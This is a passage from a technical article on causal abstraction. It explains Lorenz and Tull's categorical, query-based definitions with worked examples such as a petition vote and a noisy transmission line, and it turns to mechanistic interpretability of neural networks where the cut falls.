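| Forward squares (τ) commute | Yes | No |
| Reversed squares (ε) commute | No | Yes |

If neither condition holds for a cluster of two values, the coarse variables no longer form a chain. With the original table for Y and the altered table for Z, the probability that Z = 1 given that Y is high is 0.75 when X is 0 but 0.825 when X is 1, so the coarse graph would need an extra arrow from X to Z. With larger clusters, the coarse variables can still form a chain by coincidence. For example, if three values of Y make Z equal 1 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, an equal mixture of the outer two gives 0.5, the same as the middle one.

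### Sufficient statistics

The reversed condition is familiar from statistics. A statistic is a function of the data, and it is sufficient for an unknown parameter if, once we know the statistic's value, the rest of the data gives no further information about the parameter. For example, the number of heads in a series of independent tosses is sufficient for the coin's bias, because the order of the results gives no further information about the bias. In the altered chain, X corresponds to the parameter, Y to the data, and τ to the statistic.

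Fritz proves a version of this in Markov categories. Let p be a channel from parameters to data and s a statistic. Then s is sufficient exactly when there is a channel α, going back from values of the statistic to data, such that

α ∘ s ∘ p = p

and s ∘ α is the identity, ignoring events of probability zero. If p is the fine mechanism for Y, s is τ and α is ε, then s ∘ p is the coarse mechanism, and the equation is the reversed square for Y. Fritz also shows that the requirement on s ∘ α is automatic if s ∘ p is complete, which roughly means that the parameter varies the output enough to distinguish any two channels applied to it. That is true in the altered chain. The two coarse rows, (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8), leave only one channel that reproduces the fine table, the one with the ratio 3:1.

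*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* applies the idea to a version of Beckers and Halpern's election example. If the winner depends only on the total number of votes, the forward squares commute for any grouping of the voters, because all vote patterns with the same group totals have the same effect. The reversed form is stricter about the grouping. It requires that, given a group's total, the advertisements do not affect who within the group voted which way. Groups of voters who respond with identical probabilities satisfy this, as do some groups whose voters have different initial leanings.

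For example, suppose two voters independently support the proposition with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1. An advertisement raises these probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, which triples the odds for both. If exactly one votes in favour, the probability that it is the first voter is 0.9, with or without the advertisement. The sum of their votes is therefore sufficient. If the advertisement had instead added 0.25 to each probability, this probability would have fallen from 0.9 to about 0.85, and the sum would not have been sufficient. For independent voters, "equally affected" must therefore mean that the advertisement multiplies both voters' odds by the same factor.

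### What the reversed form assumes about interventions

Because ε is random, it fails the determinism equation, which means it doesn't commute with copy maps. The reversed equations therefore hold for single mechanisms and for stacks of them, but not for every diagram. Strictly, a natural transformation on the whole syntax category would have to commute with copy maps too, so ε could not be random.

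The problem appears when Y has a second child. Add a variable V to the altered chain, with the same mechanism as Z but its own independent randomness. In the coarse model, Z and V are independent given that Y is high, so both equal 1 with probability 0.75² = 0.5625. In the fine model, both depend on the same value of Y, so the probability is 0.75 × 0.7² + 0.25 × 0.9² = 0.57. The difference is small here, but it shows that the coarse graph is wrong, because the detail hidden by merging acts as a common cause of Z and V. The forward form avoids this problem because the values it merges have identical effects, so merging them hides no relevant detail.

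The gap is larger for interventions on Y. Setting Y to 1 makes Z equal 1 with probability 0.7, and setting it to 2 gives 0.9, but the coarse model predicts 0.75 for setting Y to high. That is correct only if Y is set to 1 three quarters of the time and to 2 otherwise. The reversed form thus requires a coarse intervention to be carried out in one particular way, whereas the forward form guarantees the same result however it is carried out. The reversed form also depends on the mechanism that produces Y. A soft intervention that changes the relative frequency of Y = 1 and Y = 2 makes the coarse entry of 0.75 wrong, even if the mechanism for Z stays the same.

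Total cholesterol fails both tests. The forward square for heart disease doesn't commute because the two components, low-density and high-density cholesterol, have opposite effects. The reversed square for cholesterol doesn't commute because different diets can produce the same total with different proportions of the components. If every diet led to the same distribution of the components at a given total, the coarse model could predict the effects of diets on heart disease. It still couldn't predict the effect of a drug that lowers only low-density cholesterol.

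## Abstraction defined by agreement on causal questions

In the altered chain, merging the values 1 and 2 of Y gives a coarse model that predicts the effects of X correctly and the effects of Y incorrectly. This model fails the forward-square condition because the mechanism for Z has no coarse version. Lorenz and Tull's definition, from February 2026, instead depends on a chosen set of causal questions, or queries. A coarse model is an abstraction if its answers to those queries match the translated answers of the fine model. The coarse version of the altered chain therefore qualifies for queries about setting X, but not for queries about setting Y. The definition is unchanged in a short version for the 2026 Applied Category Theory conference.

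The LessWrong forum post *public static what is abstraction* informally describes an abstraction in the same way, as a high-level map that still gives reliable predictions for some set of queries. Lorenz and Tull make this idea precise by applying naturality to queries instead of mechanisms.

### Queries and alignments

A query signature consists of types, which are usually variables, and queries. Each query is a named box with a list of input types and a list of output types. For the chain X → Y → Z, the query with input Y and output Z represents the question of how Z is distributed when someone sets Y. The answer in a causal model is a channel, here the mechanism for Z. The signature generates a free category, just as mechanism boxes generate the syntax category, and a model's answers form a functor from this category to FStoch.

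The query from Y to Z corresponds to the diagram in the syntax category that remains after opening Y. The query do(Y = 2) includes a specific value, and values are part of the model, not its graph. Lorenz and Tull call the first kind of query abstract and the second concrete. "Open" is a less confusing name for the first kind here, because such a query leaves the value unspecified.

Comparing a low-level model L with a high-level model H requires an alignment (π, τ). For each high-level type X, π(X) is a list of low-level types, and τ_X is a surjective function from the values of π(X) to the values of X. A high-level query Q_H from X to Y is consistent with a low-level query Q_L from π(X) to π(Y) if

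τ_Y ∘ Q_L = Q_H ∘ τ_X

In other words, answering the low-level query and translating the result gives the same distribution as translating the input and answering the high-level query. In the original chain, the query from Y to Z passes:

| Value given to Y | Z = 1 in the fine model | Translation of the value | Z = 1 in the coarse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | low | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.7 | high | 0.7 |
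| 2 | 0.7 | high | 0.7 |

In the altered chain this query fails, just as the forward square for Z did. But the query from X to the pair (Y, Z) is consistent if the coarse entry for "high" is 0.75. When X is 0, the coarse model gives a probability of 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 that Y is high and Z is 1, and the fine model gives 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.3. When X is 1, both models give 0.6. The previous section needed a random translation ε from coarse values to fine ones to handle this case, but here the ordinary τ is enough because the definition leaves out the query that fails.

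Naturality requires only one equation per query. As with mechanisms, the equations then extend automatically to any diagram made of queries. This extension matters little for queries because the answer to each one already depends on the whole model, whereas mechanisms must be combined to describe the whole model.

### From coarse to fine and from fine to coarse

In a downward abstraction, π also sends each high-level query to a low-level query, and each pair must be consistent. This makes π a functor from the high-level category of queries to the low-level one, and τ a natural transformation. For the chain, π sends the coarse query from Y to Z to the fine query from Y to Z, and the table above shows that a single equation between channels holds.

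An upward abstraction uses a map ω from low-level queries to high-level ones. It suits concrete interventions, since several of them often have the same translation. In the chain, for example, do(Y = 1) and do(Y = 2) translate to the same high-level query. Every high-level query must be the translation of at least one low-level query, but ω may be undefined for some low-level queries, since an intervention on a fine detail may have no high-level counterpart. Both kinds of abstraction compose, so one can abstract in steps through an intermediate model.

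Fixing the input values turns a downward abstraction into an upward one. Take a high-level query Q and its low-level counterpart π(Q), feed a value s into π(Q), and define

ω(π(Q), s) = (Q, τ(s))

The consistency equation for Q is τ ∘ π(Q) = Q ∘ τ. Feeding a low-level value s into both sides gives the equation required for the upward abstraction. Because τ is surjective, every high-level value is the translation of some s, so ω reaches every concrete high-level query. Each row of the table is one of these concrete equations. Conversely, for finite sets, a channel is determined by its rows, so if the concrete equations hold for every low-level value, the open equation holds too.

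Lorenz and Tull consider downward abstractions more fundamental. A functor and a natural transformation describe them completely, and most published definitions of causal abstraction are downward abstractions with the values filled in. They suspect that researchers adopted the upward form because they had particular interventions in mind and were less familiar with open models. Lorenz and Tull also show that any upward abstraction splits into two downward ones, through an intermediate model with the high-level variables and one query for each low-level intervention that ω translates. In the chain, the intermediate model has separate queries for do(Y = 1) and do(Y = 2), which have identical answers.

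When do-interventions cover all values of finite variables, the same pairs of models qualify under upward and downward abstraction, so the choice between them is mainly one of presentation. The choice matters more when only some values are relevant. For example, if a laboratory can set Y to 0 or 1 but not to 2, it can test only two of the table's three rows. An upward abstraction can include just those two interventions, but a downward abstraction with Y as an input requires all three rows to agree.

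### Exact transformations and constructive abstraction

The older definitions differ in which queries they include:

| Definition | Queries | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | A chosen list of interventions | Upward |
| Constructive abstraction | Every set of high-level variables, opened | Downward |
| Interchange abstraction | Sets of variables that take their values from other inputs | Downward |
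| Counterfactual abstraction | Several opened copies of a model with the same noise | Downward |

For the exact transformations of Rubenstein and colleagues, the queries are the permitted interventions. The signature has only two types, one for all the inputs together and one for all the outputs. The function τ therefore translates the whole output at once, and a coarse variable doesn't need its own cluster of fine variables.

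Lorenz and Tull's version differs slightly from the original by Rubenstein and colleagues. It allows any change to the mechanisms, as does *Causal Abstraction* by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), whereas Rubenstein and colleagues consider only do-interventions. It also drops a condition on the order of interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues describe a room with two light bulbs, where removing both bulbs extends the intervention of removing one. They require the translation of the larger intervention to extend the translation of the smaller one. As a more natural replacement, Lorenz and Tull suggest the stronger condition that translating two successive interventions should give the same result as performing their translations in succession, but they don't include it in the definition.

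They do require τ to be surjective as well. This excludes the pair of unrelated models from Beckers and Halpern, where τ sent everything to a single outcome, but it doesn't remove the underlying problem. If the only query is "do nothing" and each model has one possible outcome, τ must map the low-level outcome to the high-level one but can assign the remaining values arbitrarily, as long as it remains surjective. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) gives a less extreme example, in which a causal relationship is deleted from a high-level model and the transformation is still exact with the same τ and list of interventions.

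Constructive abstraction, with its disjoint clusters of low-level variables, fixes the list of queries. The clusters for the high-level inputs must together contain all the low-level inputs. For every set S of high-level variables that are not inputs, the definition requires

τ ∘ L_do(π(S)) = H_do(S) ∘ τ

Here H_do(S) is the channel from the inputs and the opened variables S to the outputs, and L_do(π(S)) is its low-level counterpart. Lorenz and Tull prove that a constructive abstraction is the same as a downward abstraction between these open do-queries, provided that π matches the inputs of the two models. They don't have to assume that the clusters are disjoint, because this follows from the query that opens all the high-level variables at once. π must send that query to a low-level query, and no query has the same variable twice among its inputs, so two clusters can't share a variable.

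Beckers and Halpern's original definition uses concrete interventions and derives ω from τ. In Schooltink and Zennaro's formulation, one applies τ to all the low-level states that agree with a given intervention. If the result is exactly the set of states that agree with some high-level intervention, ω maps the low-level intervention to that high-level one. Otherwise the low-level intervention has no translation.

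Beckers and Halpern also conjectured that, under mild technical conditions, clusters exist whenever an abstraction covers every high-level do-intervention. Lorenz and Tull find that this holds in their framework if the low-level interventions are also do-interventions. Their assumptions differ from Beckers and Halpern's, so their result doesn't settle the conjecture. With more general low-level interventions, a coarse variable can correspond to a pattern spread across many fine variables, in which case clusters need not exist.

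### The petition: 99 voters in three groups

Lorenz and Tull illustrate constructive abstraction with a version of Beckers and Halpern's election in which 99 people vote on a petition. The variables A₁ and A₂ record which of two advertisements the campaign runs. Person i has an input U_i, which determines how they respond to the advertisements, and two further inputs determine A₁ and A₂. All the mechanisms are functions:

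X_i = f_i(A₁, A₂, U_i)

T = X₁ + … + X₉₉

The high-level model replaces the individual votes with the totals G₁, G₂ and G₃ of three groups of 33 votes, and replaces T with a variable T′ that is 1 if the petition passes (G₁ + G₂ + G₃ > 49). The alignment maps G₁ to the votes X₁, …, X₃₃, maps G₂ and G₃ to the votes in their groups, and maps T′ to T. The function τ adds up the votes in each group, sets T′ to 1 if T > 49 and to 0 otherwise, and leaves the advertisements and inputs unchanged.

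To verify the query that opens G₁, suppose someone supplies the votes x₁ to x₃₃.

- **Intervene, then translate.** Remove the mechanisms of the first 33 people and insert the supplied votes. The other 66 people respond to the advertisements as usual, and T is the sum of all 99 votes. Applying τ gives the group totals g₁, g₂ and g₃, and the petition passes if T > 49.
- **Translate, then intervene.** Add up the supplied votes to get g₁. Remove the mechanism for G₁ and insert g₁. The advertisements and inputs are the same as before, and the mechanisms for G₂ and G₃ add up the same individual responses, so they give g₂ and g₃. The petition passes if g₁ + g₂ + g₃ > 49.

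The results agree because T = g₁ + g₂ + g₃. In the string diagram, the main step is to slide the addition past a copy map. One copy of the group's votes goes to the output and another to the count. Because addition is deterministic, adding the votes and then copying the sum gives the same result as copying the votes and then adding each copy.

If 20 people in the first group vote in favour and the other groups contribute 18 and 11, the total is 49 and the petition fails. If 21 people in the first group vote in favour, it passes. There are 573,166,440 ways to choose which 20 of the 33 vote in favour, and all of them translate to G₁ = 20. In the upward form, 2³³ low-level interventions on the group (about 8.6 billion) correspond to 34 high-level ones. The downward form covers them all with one equation. The high-level model has six variables that are not inputs, so the full definition requires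 64 equations, one for each subset of those six.

An intervention that sets only voter 3's vote to 1 has no translation. The states in which voter 3 is in favour have group totals from 1 to 33, and no intervention on G₁ allows exactly those totals. This resolves the earlier difficulty with voter 3, since ω can be undefined for this intervention without affecting the rest of the abstraction.

Any grouping of the voters works, as with the forward squares. The high-level model keeps each person's input, so the mechanism for G₁ can add up 33 different responses, but the high-level model then has as many inputs as the low-level one. Giving the inputs independent distributions and hiding them makes the high-level model much smaller. The mechanism for G₁ then becomes a table with the probability of each total for each combination of advertisements.

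The abstraction depends on every vote having the same weight. If voter 1's vote counted twice, 20 votes in favour from the first group could contribute either 20 or 21 to T. With 29 more from the other groups, the result would depend on whether voter 1 was among the 20, which G₁ doesn't record.

### Interchange and counterfactual queries

Constructive abstraction requires agreement for all values of the low-level variables, including combinations that the model never produces. Interchange queries use only values that arise when the model runs. Each query has a base input and one further input for each of several disjoint sets of variables. Each set takes the value it would have on its own further input, while the rest of the model runs on the base input. An interchange abstraction requires consistency for every such query. Lorenz and Tull show that this is the constructive abstraction condition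 restricted to values obtained in this way.

For example, let X be an input with values 0 and 1. Let Y be 0 when X is 0 and 2 when X is 1, so that Y is never 1, and let Z be 1 only when Y is 2. Merge the values 1 and 2 of Y into "high", and let the coarse Z be 1 exactly when Y is high. An interchange intervention can only set Y to 0 or 2, and the coarse model predicts Z correctly in both cases. But do(Y = 1) makes Z equal 0, while the coarse model predicts 1. The coarse model is therefore an interchange abstraction but not a constructive one. The interchange condition is convenient for neural networks because it can be tested by running the fine model on different inputs and transferring values between the runs.

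Counterfactual queries apply to structural models. As in the earlier medical example, a query of this kind runs several copies of the functions with the same noise, with a chosen set of variables opened in each copy. The answer is a joint distribution over what would happen in the different copies. Two models can agree on every do-query and still differ in this joint distribution, as the two structural versions of the mechanism for Z do:

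| Z when Y = 0 | Z when Y = 1 | Probability with one noise variable | Probability with two coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

If the noise is hidden and τ leaves every value unchanged, each version is a constructive abstraction of the other, but neither is a counterfactual abstraction.

Counterfactual abstraction is essentially due to Xia and Bareinboim. Their condition, Q-τ consistency, requires agreement on a chosen list of concrete counterfactual questions, and in Lorenz and Tull's terms it is an upward abstraction. It translates only the ordinary variables, whereas Beckers and Halpern also require a translation of the noise. Xia and Bareinboim prove that if two models agree on all counterfactual questions, one can replace each with a model that has the same counterfactual answers, so that the new pair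 satisfies Beckers and Halpern's definition of constructive abstraction.

The general definition does not require the models to be causal, so Lorenz and Tull also apply it to quantum circuits, with a classical causal model as the high-level explanation. The queries open wires in the circuit or exchange their states between runs. However, one can't freely add an intermediate variable to the outputs, because quantum states can't be copied.

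### What the modeller has to choose

The definition leaves the choice of queries to the modeller, and Lorenz and Tull note that there is no consensus on which notion of abstraction suits which situation. The choice can determine whether two models with opposite causal directions count as equivalent. The earlier models X → Y and Y → X have the same joint distribution. If the only query is what happens without intervention, each is an abstraction of the other, with τ leaving every value unchanged. They no longer count as equivalent if the query that opens X is added.

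The modeller also has to decide whether noise is hidden or counts as an input. Suppose the coarse model is the earlier example, in which Y is 1 exactly when X differs from a fair coin U, and in the fine model Y copies U. The models agree on every do-query about X and Y if U is hidden. They disagree if U is an input, because for a fixed U, changing X changes Y only in the coarse model. The agreement also depends on the coin being fair. If U were 1 with probability 0.6, setting X to 1 would give Y = 1 with probability 0.6 in the fine model and 0.4 in the coarse one.

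This is an instance of Beckers and Halpern's objection that a convenient choice of probabilities can hide a real difference between models. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* argues that its definition avoids the objection because it requires consistency under intervention independently of the probability measure. In Lorenz and Tull's framework, the remedy is to include U as an input or as a variable that queries can open, since a model without U can't express the difference.

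Restricting the queries is one way to deal with interventions that have different effects but the same translation. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) take another in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*. They point out that most existing definitions fail for such interventions, and they aim to extend causal abstraction to cover them. Lorenz and Tull leave it to later work to determine how this extension fits into the categorical framework.

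For the altered chain, leaving out the query that opens Y is reasonable if X is the only variable anyone can set, because the coarse model then correctly predicts the effects of every available intervention. If someone later finds a way to set Y directly, the model's success with X is no evidence that it will predict the result, so the new query has to be checked against the fine model.

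## When agreement under intervention reaches the mechanisms

Constructive abstraction requires two models to agree whenever someone opens a set of high-level variables. The mechanism-by-mechanism definition requires a low-level diagram for each high-level box. These requirements are closer than they look, because a mechanism is itself the answer to a query. If we open all the parents of X and ask only for X, what remains is the box for X. A constructive abstraction therefore already guarantees that each high-level mechanism c_X gives the right probabilities:

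τ ∘ L_do(π(Pa(X))) = c_X ∘ τ

(The low-level side may have further inputs, but their values cannot affect the translated result.)

Lorenz and Tull show that two models can agree on every do-intervention even when some high-level mechanism has no corresponding low-level diagram, or when the low-level diagrams for different mechanisms do not fit together.

### Abstraction between components

Lorenz and Tull call the stronger notion a component-level abstraction. It is a downward abstraction with an additional functor π^S, which sends each high-level box c to a diagram of low-level boxes. It has to meet two conditions:

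- **Squares.** The probabilities agree for each box, so that τ ∘ π^S(c) = c ∘ τ.
- **Diagrams.** Take the high-level diagram for any query and replace each box with its image under π^S. The result must be the low-level diagram for the corresponding query.

The condition on diagrams is an equation in the low-level syntax category, so it has to hold whatever the tables contain. If the models are causal and the queries are the open do-queries of constructive abstraction, the result is a mechanism-level abstraction. The general definition also covers other models made of boxes, such as a quantum circuit in which several hardware gates carry out each operation.

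The constructive abstraction determines π^S. Since c_X is what remains after opening the parents of X, its image must be what remains of the low-level diagram after opening the parents' clusters. Being mechanism-level is therefore a property that a constructive abstraction either has or lacks.

The boxes in that image belong to a set that Lorenz and Tull call α(X). It contains every member of the cluster π(X), along with every low-level variable that has a directed path to π(X) avoiding the clusters of X's parents. For example, if we leave Y out of the chain X → Y → Z, α(X) contains only X, while α(Z) contains Y and Z.

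Three conditions on these sets decide whether a constructive abstraction is mechanism-level:

- It is **simple** if α(X) never contains a member of another variable's cluster.
- It is **extra-simple** if α(X) and α(Y) never overlap for different variables X and Y.
- It is **full** if, for every parent of X that is not an input, each low-level variable in the parent's cluster has a directed path to π(X).

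Lorenz and Tull's main theorem on the subject states which conditions are necessary and sufficient for each kind of syntax:

| Syntax | Condition on the constructive abstraction |
|---|---|
| Free Cartesian category | Simple |
| Free Markov category | Extra-simple |
| Free cd-category | Extra-simple and full |

The theorem assumes that every high-level variable with a mechanism is an output, and that every low-level input has at least one possible distribution.

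### Why the syntax matters

The low-level diagram for a do-query contains no repeated boxes, no boxes for opened variables and no boxes without a path to an output. Replacing high-level boxes with their images can break each of these rules.

If a low-level variable V is in both α(X) and α(Y), the images of the mechanisms for X and Y both contain the box for V. A high-level diagram with both mechanisms therefore maps to a low-level diagram with two copies of that box. In Markov syntax, this diagram is different from one with a single box whose output is copied, so the abstraction must be extra-simple. In Cartesian syntax the two diagrams are equal, so α(X) and α(Y) can overlap.

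But Cartesian syntax can't repair an abstraction that isn't simple. Suppose α(X) contains a variable V from the cluster of Y, where Y is not a parent of X. Opening Y should remove the box for V and replace its output with a supplied value. But the image of X's mechanism has its own box for V, which remains. One part of the diagram then uses the supplied value and another a computed one, and no law about copying makes these equal.

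Fullness concerns unused boxes. If the cluster for Y contains Y₁, which affects X, and Y₂, which doesn't, a query about X alone produces a low-level diagram that includes the box for Y₂ but discards its output. Markov syntax deletes this box, but cd-syntax keeps it, so in cd-syntax the diagram differs from the one for the low-level query.

The definition of fullness needs a small correction. The path from a parent's cluster to its child's cluster must avoid the clusters of the child's other parents. Suppose both models are the chain X → Y → Z, but the high-level graph has an additional arrow from X to Z, even though the table for Z does not depend on X. The path from X through Y to Z satisfies the definition as printed. If we open Y and ask for Z, however, the high-level diagram includes the box for X because of the additional arrow. The image of this diagram discards the output of that box,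 whereas the low-level diagram for the same query has no such box.

Grouping variables never causes an overlap by itself. Suppose every low-level variable belongs to a cluster, and the high-level graph has an arrow wherever a low-level arrow leads from one cluster to another. Any path into π(X) from outside must then pass through the cluster of a parent, so α(X) is π(X). An abstraction can fail to be extra-simple only if it leaves out a low-level variable or one of these arrows. This is consistent with the equivalence that Schooltink and Zennaro prove between clustered graphs and constructive abstraction, though Lorenz and Tull leave the interpretation of that result in their framework to later work.

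### Leaving out a shared cause

In one of Lorenz and Tull's examples, the low-level model has the arrows W → Z, Z → X and Z → Y. The high-level model leaves out Z and has the arrows W → X and W → Y. All the mechanisms are functions. For instance, let the input W be an integer from 0 to 3, let Z be 1 if W is odd and 0 if it is even, and let X = Z and Y = 1 − Z. The high-level model computes X and Y directly from W, and τ leaves every value unchanged.

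The models agree on every do-query. For example, when W is 3, both models give X = 1 and Y = 0, and Y stays 0 if X is set to 0. But α(X) contains X and Z, and α(Y) contains Y and Z, so the abstraction is simple but not extra-simple. The image of the high-level diagram copies W and computes Z twice, while the low-level diagram computes Z once and copies the result. The abstraction is therefore mechanism-level in Cartesian syntax but not in Markov syntax.

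Markov syntax needs to be stricter because it doesn't include the tables, so a diagram allowed for an accurate Z would also be allowed for a noisy one. Suppose Z indicates whether W is odd with only 90 per cent accuracy. In the low-level model X and Y still always differ, because both depend on the same value of Z. With two separate boxes for Z, they would differ only 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). No high-level model with the arrows W → X and W → Y could be correct for this Z, since it would make X and Y independent given W.

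Moving Z into the cluster for W repairs the example. Then α(W) contains W and Z, α(X) contains only X, and α(Y) contains only Y. The box for Z occurs once, in the image of W's mechanism, and the abstraction is mechanism-level in Markov syntax too.

But the repair changes the high-level model. W needs its own mechanism, because an alignment must match inputs with inputs and Z is not an input. The high-level W must also keep the value of Z. In Lorenz and Tull's version τ is the identity, so the value of W becomes a pair such as (3, 1). Someone can now set W to (3, 0), a combination that never occurs without intervention, and X will be 0. If τ kept only the number 3, it would translate (3, 0) and (3, 1) identically even though they have different effects on X.

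### Leaving out an arrow

In another of their examples, a high-level variable has no parents, but its low-level cluster depends on an input. A noisy transmission line has this form. The input M is a one-bit message, S is the bit sent, which copies M, and R is the bit received, which differs from S with probability 0.1. An alarm A goes off exactly when S and R differ.

The high-level model replaces S and R with a single variable E, which is 1 if there was an error. E has no parents and equals 1 with probability 0.1, and A copies E. The models agree on every do-query:

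- Without intervention, the error rate is 0.1 for either message, and the alarm goes off exactly when there is an error.
- If someone supplies S and R, the alarm depends only on whether they differ, which is the value of E.
- Setting the alarm has no effect on errors.

Yet the mechanism for E has no low-level counterpart. Its image would have to be a diagram that outputs S and R without any input, but the box for S needs a value of M, and M is an input without a box. Changing the syntax doesn't help, because the laws for copying and discarding can't supply the missing message. The abstraction isn't even simple, because α(E) contains M, which is in a different cluster.

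Giving M a mechanism, such as a fair coin, doesn't solve the problem. The image of E's mechanism could then generate its own message, but it would keep doing so after someone opened M and supplied a different one. The error rate would be the same, but the diagram would not be the low-level diagram for that query.

Adding a high-level arrow from M to E does solve the problem. M is then a parent of E, α(E) contains only S and R, and the mechanism for E corresponds to the boxes that send and receive the bit. The new arrow makes no difference to the error rate, so no experiment on the high-level model could reveal it. It represents only the fact that an error in the low-level model requires a message.

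### A definition without interventions

Lorenz and Tull's theorem also implies, perhaps surprisingly in their view, that one can define mechanism-level abstraction in Markov syntax without mentioning interventions or queries. The definition requires only a functor π^S and a surjective natural transformation τ. The functor must send the whole high-level network diagram to a low-level network diagram, inputs to inputs, outputs to outputs, and variables with mechanisms to variables with mechanisms.

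A single diagram is enough because it contains every high-level mechanism. All the variables with mechanisms are outputs, so none of their boxes can disappear. If the image contains no low-level box twice, the sets α(X) don't overlap, and each low-level box in the image belongs to exactly one high-level mechanism. Opening a high-level variable then removes the same group of boxes from both diagrams. The squares for the remaining mechanisms still commute, and so does any diagram made from them.

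For the petition with 99 voters, this replaces 64 equations between do-queries with six squares and one check of the graph. Lorenz and Tull show that this example is mechanism-level in both Markov and Cartesian syntax.

Interventions still matter under the corollary. The squares compare separate mechanisms, and a model's mechanisms already determine what happens when someone replaces one of them, so the choice of boxes contains the information about interventions. Agreement between overall distributions isn't enough, as the earlier models X → Y and Y → X show.

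### The correction to an earlier theorem

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* contains a theorem that its categorical definition is equivalent to agreement on all interventional distributions, for models whose high-level variables correspond to disjoint clusters. Lorenz and Tull show that the definition needs a correction and that the equivalence fails even for the corrected definition.

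The correction changes which diagrams represent interventions. The original definition uses every diagram in which no box occurs twice. As shown earlier, this rule can allow several diagrams for the same inputs and outputs. Lorenz and Tull keep only the normalised network diagrams, where a supplied variable has no box of its own, and treat them as a list of queries instead of a category.

With this change, the definition becomes mechanism-level abstraction in Markov syntax, except that it doesn't require τ to be surjective. The original proof infers surjectivity from τ turning the low-level distribution into the high-level one, but that shows only that τ reaches every high-level value that has positive probability. By Lorenz and Tull's theorem, the corrected definition covers exactly the extra-simple constructive abstractions.

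A smaller version of the shared-cause example shows what the functor requirement excludes. It has no W, Z is always 1, X equals Z, and Y equals 1 − Z. In the high-level model, X and Y are unconnected, X is always 1, and Y is always 0. The two models agree on all interventional distributions, but the functor would have to send the two unconnected boxes to a diagram with two boxes for Z, and the low-level diagram has only one.

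The original proof does not account for this case. Its reasoning is that if matching up the diagrams did not give a functor, some high-level interventional distribution would have no low-level counterpart. In this example every distribution has one, but the low-level diagram for X and Y together is not the diagram for X placed beside the diagram for Y. Under the paper's rule for graphs, Z cannot be deleted because it has two children, so the rule and the corrected definition both exclude the example. Only the claim that they cover every case of agreement under intervention is wrong. Lorenz and Tull, in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction (Extended Abstract)*, accordingly describe the earlier work as formalising a sub-class of constructive abstractions.

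### Whether a good abstraction should be mechanism-level

The best argument for the stronger requirement is that it limits the effect of changes to the low-level model. In an extra-simple abstraction, each low-level box contributes to at most one high-level mechanism. If a box's table changes, at most one square needs rechecking, and the others still commute.

Without this property, a small change can make the high-level graph itself wrong. Suppose Z and V are hidden fair coins, X equals Z, and Y is 1 exactly when Z and V differ. X and Y are independent fair coins, and setting either has no effect on the other, so a high-level model with two unconnected coins agrees on every do-query. If V instead lands on 1 with probability 0.6, X and Y match only 40 per cent of the time, and no model with two unconnected coins is correct. The abstraction is not extra-simple, because Z is in both α(X) and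 α(Y).

The other examples depend on special tables in the same way. Leaving out the shared cause Z works because Z has no randomness of its own, and leaving out the arrow from M to E works because both messages have the same error rate. If the line corrupted a 1 more often than a 0, E would depend on M and the arrow would be needed.

On the other hand, a model of errors that doesn't mention the message is useful, and it is correct for every intervention it describes as long as the line treats both bits alike. Requiring a mechanism-level abstraction would rule this model out or add an arrow with no observable effect. The requirement also depends on how someone draws the low-level graph, because an extra arrow that makes no difference to any table can enlarge α(X) and create an overlap without changing the answer to any do-query.

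The requirement is therefore best justified when the low-level mechanisms may change, or when researchers know the graph better than the tables. It is less justified for a fixed low-level model whose answers researchers can compute directly. Lorenz and Tull recommend Markov syntax for typical causal models and Cartesian syntax for deterministic ones, where an abstraction only has to be simple.

They leave open whether all constructive abstractions of practical interest meet even that condition, and whether every good abstraction should. The main examples in Beckers and Halpern's paper, including the petition, are mechanism-level. But in these textbook cases someone built the high-level model by grouping the low-level model's variables, so they are weak evidence about high-level models that people propose first and then look for in an existing system.

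## Trained neural networks as low-level models

Nobody chooses the internal variables of a trained neural network for their meaning, so a high-level model of the network usually starts as a hypothesis, such as an algorithm the network might use for the task. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, with the network as the low-level causal model and each hypothesis about its algorithm as a high-level one.

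### The network as a causal model

A feedforward network can be written as an open causal model whose variables are its inputs, its outputs and the activation of each unit (or neuron). A unit's parents are the variables with connections into it. The unit's mechanism multiplies their values by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with 0. The inputs have no mechanisms. Overriding a unit's activation during a run is a do-intervention.

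Geiger and colleagues use a slightly different definition. They leave out probability because they study deterministic networks, and they derive the graph from the mechanisms instead of starting with it. Each mechanism is a function of the values of all the variables, and Y is a parent of X if changing Y alone can change X. A connection with weight zero therefore produces no arrow, although one could still draw it as a wire in a string diagram.

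Lorenz and Tull remark that any network forms a causal model "in a purely formal way", and that whether its variables are interesting or interpretable is a separate question. A network with random weights is also a causal model in this sense. Writing the model down reveals nothing new. As Geiger and colleagues point out, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, but these facts don't give people an understanding of what it does. In a network, unlike in weather, brains or economies, researchers can measure and set every low-level variable exactly, so they can strictly test a proposed high-level model.

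The string-diagram approach to this problem builds on *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024; XAI is explainable AI), which describes many kinds of AI model, including decision trees, neural networks and transformers, as functors from a category of diagrams to a category of processes. A diagram alone doesn't make a model interpretable, since the individual neurons may mean nothing to us. An interpretation is an additional, partial map that assigns human concepts to wires and boxes, and meanings to particular values. For example, a wire in an image model might stand for brightness, with 0 meaning dark and 1 meaning bright.

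In most networks, only the inputs and outputs have such meanings. Tull and colleagues therefore favour models whose internal parts are meaningful from the start, though they leave open how to learn such models from data. With causal abstraction, one can instead keep the network and relate it to a second model whose variables already have meanings.

They also distinguish the causal structure of a model from that of the world it describes. Suppose a network predicts lung cancer from age and smoking. Changing the smoking input may change the prediction, but this is a fact about the network, and we can't infer from it how smoking affects cancer.

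### Where randomness enters

Once someone specifies all the inputs, a deterministic network has only one possible output. This limits which high-level models can match it exactly. In the consistency equation

τ ∘ L = H ∘ τ

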